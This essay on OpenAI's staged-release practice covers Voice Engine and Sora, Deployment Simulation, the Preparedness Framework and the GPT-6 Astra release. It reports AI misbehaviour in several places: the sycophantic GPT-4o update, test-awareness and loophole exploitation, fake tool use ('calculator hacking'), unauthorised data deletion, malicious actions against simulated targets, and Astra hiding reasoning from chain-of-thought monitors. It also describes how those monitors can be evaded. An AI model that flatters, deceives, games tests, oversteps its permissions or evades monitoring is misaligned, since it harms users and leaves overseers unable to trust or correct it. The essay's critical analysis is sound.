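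So the closure doesn't show that OpenAI stops a release when the harm gets too great. It also didn't undo the harm. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) reported that Sam Gregory of the human-rights group WITNESS argued the damage to people's trust in video would outlast the app.

### What a small preview can show

A preview with a few partners can reveal a lot about a product. OpenAI learned that Voice Engine could help people with speech impairments, and that a clone of a French speaker's voice keeps its French accent in English. Partners can also show whether consent procedures are practical. It's much harder to learn from them how often the public would abuse the model, even if no partner misuses it.

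The earlier estimate for DALL·E 2, that a clean record among 1,000 users is consistent with abuse by about 3 in 1,000, follows from a general rule. Suppose that each use of a model has the same small probability, p, of causing an incident, and that the uses are independent. The chance of n uses without an incident is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate consistent with a clean record at 95% confidence, which is about 3/n when p is small. If 3,000 uses produce no incident, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, and if 300,000 produce none, it is probably below 1 in 100,000. Even then, a service that handled 10 million uses a day could have up to 100 incidents daily.

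This calculation makes a preview like Voice Engine's look safer than the evidence supports, because the uses aren't independent. A partner that ignores the consent rule may ignore it in thousands of clips, while a careful partner may never break it, so it makes more sense to count partners. If all 10 partners behaved well, the exact formula still allows up to 26% of similar partners to be misusing the model. The 3/n shortcut gives 30% because it is only a rough approximation for such small numbers. OpenAI's two 2024 posts don't give the number of clips or incidents, so outsiders can't make even this calculation with real data.

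The larger problem, which DALL·E 2's hand-picked early users also posed, is that the bound applies only to people like those in the preview. More partners or clips would not solve this. Imagine that 1 in 1,000 members of the public would use a voice-cloning tool for fraud, and that OpenAI's selection process turns all of them away. The preview could produce a billion clips without an incident, and the calculated bound would fall almost to zero. If OpenAI then admitted a million members of the public, about 1,000 would be fraudsters. Any criminals who did get into the preview could wait until the company relaxed its checks before committing fraud.

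Red teaming, in which companies pay people to act like the users they would refuse, can fill part of this gap. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI planned to give its network of outside testers access to Voice Engine for this purpose. These testers can show that a form of abuse is possible, but not how many people will attempt it.

Experts did not rate staged release among the best ways to reduce AI's risks. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks on whether each of 27 measures would reduce four kinds of large-scale risk. One measure was staged access through an API, widened as monitoring increased confidence in the model's safety.

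At least 91% of the experts considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible. Uuk and colleagues drew eight priorities from the experts' ratings and preferred combinations of measures, but staged access was not among them. The priorities included independent audits before release, which 62% to 87% of the experts agreed would work, depending on the risk. They also included the company's own risk assessments before release (70% to 86%) and the reporting of safety incidents (70% to 91%).

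The survey measured opinion, and only 7.9% of the experts worked in industry, where people have the most experience with staged releases. The experts were also asked to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and competent regulators oversaw it. OpenAI's previews were voluntary, and the company judged the results itself, so even a high rating for staged release would not have fully applied to Voice Engine or Sora.

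The checks before release that the experts preferred have since become harder to rely on. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when someone is testing them and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. This gives developers of such models more reason to watch early users closely, even though those users can't show how everyone else will behave.

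## The 2025 dispute over gradual release and the limits on GPT-6 Astra

In March 2025, OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. It argued that if progress is continuous, what developers learn from one model generally helps them make the next one safe, so deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive in a single jump, from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. Developers could practise for such a jump only by treating weak models with more caution than they seemed to need.

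The post made an exception for models whose risks outweigh their benefits. OpenAI wrote that it might confine such a model to a restricted environment, "limit to trusted users", or release only the tools and technologies the model had developed. As companies now practise it, trusted access means giving only vetted users a model's riskier capabilities.

OpenAI also conceded that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. This weakens its argument, because a developer can't be sure in advance which lessons will carry over.

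### What the critics disputed

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI and had helped plan the release of GPT-2, praised most of the post but accused the company of rewriting history. OpenAI had attributed its caution over GPT-2 to the old belief in a sudden jump. Brundage replied that none of the caution rested on that belief (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He said OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, consistent with iterative deployment.

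The record mostly supports him, since the reasons OpenAI gave in 2019 were about misuse. "None of it" may be too strong, though, because one employee described to Shevlane a wish to get researchers used to withholding work, and that sounds a lot like practising for AGI.

Brundage cared about the history because of what it implied about the burden of proof. He thought that, by the post's reasoning, concerns were alarmist unless someone had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers", and without that evidence the company should "just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

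Altman moved closer to Brundage's version a year later, in *Our principles* (2026). He wrote that nervousness about GPT-2 had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, so he no longer presented the two as opposites. But he also called the worry "misplaced" in retrospect, which doesn't answer Brundage, because a precaution can be reasonable even if the danger never appears. Altman also promised to err on the side of caution under uncertainty and to relax limits as evidence came in, which is close to the rule Brundage wanted on the burden of proof. He added that iterative deployment was not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that he expected periods when developers and governments would have to solve serious problems before going further.

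Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, questioned whether OpenAI's releases suit iterative deployment. He told Nolan that the approach works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time, but that some of OpenAI's systems might differ a lot from their predecessors. Even when progress follows a smooth trend, a new model can be a big step from the last one if the trend is steep or the company waits long enough between releases.

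Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI's dangers, objected that under gradual release the public may encounter harmful capabilities before OpenAI has fully mitigated them. He called this "reckless experimenting on the public" and said, as Mizrahi had in his comparison with drug trials, that no other industry would be allowed to do it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, published a broader reply, *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, in a series that gives individual authors' views. The reply points out that "continuous" progress is progress that follows the existing trend, which need not be slow. OpenAI itself expected AI to change the world more than it has changed since the 1500s, with the transformation beginning within a few years, and being able to predict such an upheaval would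 not make it manageable.

The same author rejects OpenAI's preference for learning from deployment over "just theoretical principles", arguing that theories rest on observations too. The author cites 50,000 years of evidence that more intelligent minds have a strategic advantage over less intelligent ones, including the large animals that died out around the time humans arrived. Building a superintelligence would test this idea further, but the author argues that nobody has a scientific duty to run an experiment that might kill everyone. The author adds that OpenAI demands evidence from people who worry while relying on its own unproven hope that more intelligent AI will help align superintelligence. OpenAI's post admits that this is "not yet proven".

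OpenAI could answer Trager's objection by taking smaller steps and Chaudhry's by finishing the safeguards first. Neither change would satisfy MIRI's author, who wants companies to stop racing to build superintelligence. How convincing that position is depends on how likely a catastrophe is at the next step.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, seven weeks after Brundage's criticism, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's tests had not caught that the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users noticed quickly, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

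OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in a post of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had done well in its standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch. It gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' doubts, and later admitted that this was the wrong call.

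The episode supports OpenAI's claim that use reveals problems that tests miss, and the company could reverse its mistake within days. The update was also a small change to an existing model, where Trager would expect the method to work best. But staged access did not help. The first users approved of the update, and a larger trial measuring the same thing would probably have given the same result, because many people enjoy flattery. The episode also illustrates Brundage's worry, since OpenAI shipped the update because its testers had a concern but no numbers to support it.

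### Testing a new model on old conversations

OpenAI has since developed a way to get some of the information that a release provides without releasing anything. It calls the method Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how it works:

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who allow it to use their data. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
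2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. Software searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI hasn't seen before.
4. Another model grades the replies for known kinds, such as disallowed sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. The share of bad replies becomes the forecast.
5. If OpenAI releases the model, it grades real conversations in the same way and compares the results with the forecast.

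The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They compared the simulation with one of OpenAI's usual tests, which uses difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 comparisons where the true rate of a type of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 12 times (92%) and the usual test 7 times (54%).

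The simulation did less well against a simple forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it. It was more accurate than that forecast for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. It did better in the cases a company most needs to know about, those where behaviour had changed substantially, and was more accurate in 8 of those 11.

The worst prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The behaviour had first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues show that the simulation would have caught it before that release, but they ran this test only after users had encountered it.

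One clear advantage of the simulated tests is that they look real. When researchers had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use, it labeled as tests at least 98.9% of the conversations from each traditional test, but only 5.1% of the simulated ones and 5.4% of the real ones. A model that can't detect a test is less likely to behave well only because it is being tested.

The method can't find rare disasters. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it. People may also use a more capable model in ways that old conversations don't contain. This mattered little for GPT-5.4, where most of the largest errors came from differences between the test setup and the live product.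 Without those differences, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. But GPT-5.4 was a modest step from GPT-5.2, so the result doesn't show that the method would stay accurate across a large jump in capability.

Deployment Simulation also complicates the choice between testing and learning from use, because the test depends on replaying recent conversations with the previous release. Outsiders can run a less accurate version with public data. Using 100,000 public conversations that volunteers had with older models, the researchers got an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold using OpenAI's own data.

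### Thresholds, and a clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. The revision dropped the Low and Medium ratings and kept two thresholds.

A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases such a model. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it introduces a kind of threat with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, this means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can carry out novel attacks on well-protected targets given only a general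 goal. A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as at release, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

The framework departs from the reasoning behind iterative deployment because it tracks only harms whose effects would be immediate or impossible to remedy, which a company could not wait to observe after release and then correct. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that past deployments provide information about existing risks, but says that new risks may require safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". Here OpenAI is arguing from theory, an approach that MIRI's author defends.

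OpenAI moved persuasion in the opposite direction, toward controls that rely much more on what happens after release. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. It would handle them through rules for its models and users and by investigating misuse. The sycophantic update followed ten days later. Any harm from it would probably not have met the framework's definition of severe harm anyway, which shows that the framework leaves much ordinary damage to other methods.

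The revision also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's, though they could be only slightly better. In his 2023 post, Altman treated a race as a reason to change course on deployment, but under this clause OpenAI could require less of itself because a competitor was careless. Even without the clause, the advisory group considers other companies' releases when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

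### Astra, August to November 2026

The Critical threshold first mattered in practice with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the model had Critical cybersecurity capabilities, and it slowed the model's development and release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. In July, other OpenAI models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a security evaluation, and OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks.

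Axios wrote that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risks. In February, Anthropic had weakened its own commitment to pause, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued. OpenAI did not use that argument for Astra, although its clause about rivals might have allowed it to.

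OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company's largest planned training run was on hold. Smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls, and the large run resumed on 28 August. Monitoring the company's models for unauthorised behaviour required extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored work used.

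It's unclear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The framework requires a halt for a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI mostly slowed down. It did not formally rate Astra Critical until 1 September, when it also declared the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but on 18 August it said the revision was still to come.

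OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced the rating, reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick a model into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. But malicious users can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI adds other safeguards, including software that detects misuse and stricter refusals for accounts it considers risky. Still, an 8.5% failure rate was too high for refusals alone to justify general access to everything Astra can do.

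OpenAI therefore staged access by capability. When it released GPT-6 Astra widely on 3 September, the public could use it for defensive tasks such as checking code for security flaws, but OpenAI blocked more dangerous work, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI planned to give the advanced cybersecurity capabilities first to a small group of testers, and then to defenders through Daybreak Blue, its trusted-access programme.

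Tests of whether Astra would misbehave on its own gave mixed results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a version of Deployment Simulation that replayed 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. Software flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult security exercises in a simulated environment. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. No real systems were at risk, and the institute could not tell how much Astra's suspicion that the targets were fake had influenced its behaviour.

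OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

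### An exception to the policy, or a different policy

One could read this as OpenAI applying the exception it described in March 2025. The company found unacceptable risks in a model, worked to reduce them, and limited the most dangerous capabilities to trusted users. It released the rest of the model to everyone else, as iterative deployment requires.

But OpenAI may also have replaced learning from use with testing before release. Internal evaluations led to Astra's delay and alignment tests stopped GPT-6.1, so neither decision required outside users to be harmed first. If the trusted testers got access to the advanced capabilities only when the public got the rest of the model, their experience can't have guided the public launch either. It could only help OpenAI decide how far to extend those capabilities afterwards.

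The second reading better describes how OpenAI decided whether to release these models, but "replaced" is too strong, because the company still based much of what it tested and built on how its models were used. OpenAI says it had strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards with each launch since February, when it released the first model it treated as High in that area. Astra's first users were OpenAI's own staff, and the company based the monitoring it introduced for the public on the system it had used with them. Brundage's burden of proof had also shifted, at least for catastrophic harms. OpenAI now had to conclude that its safeguards were sufficient before it could release a Critical model, though it still made that judgement itself.

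The shift towards testing also met the problem, reported earlier by Bengio and colleagues, that models can recognise tests. Apollo Research, an outside group given three days to examine a near-final Astra, found that the model mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting. Apollo therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. Monitoring the model after release has a similar weakness. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information there. Astra also sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI instructed it to.
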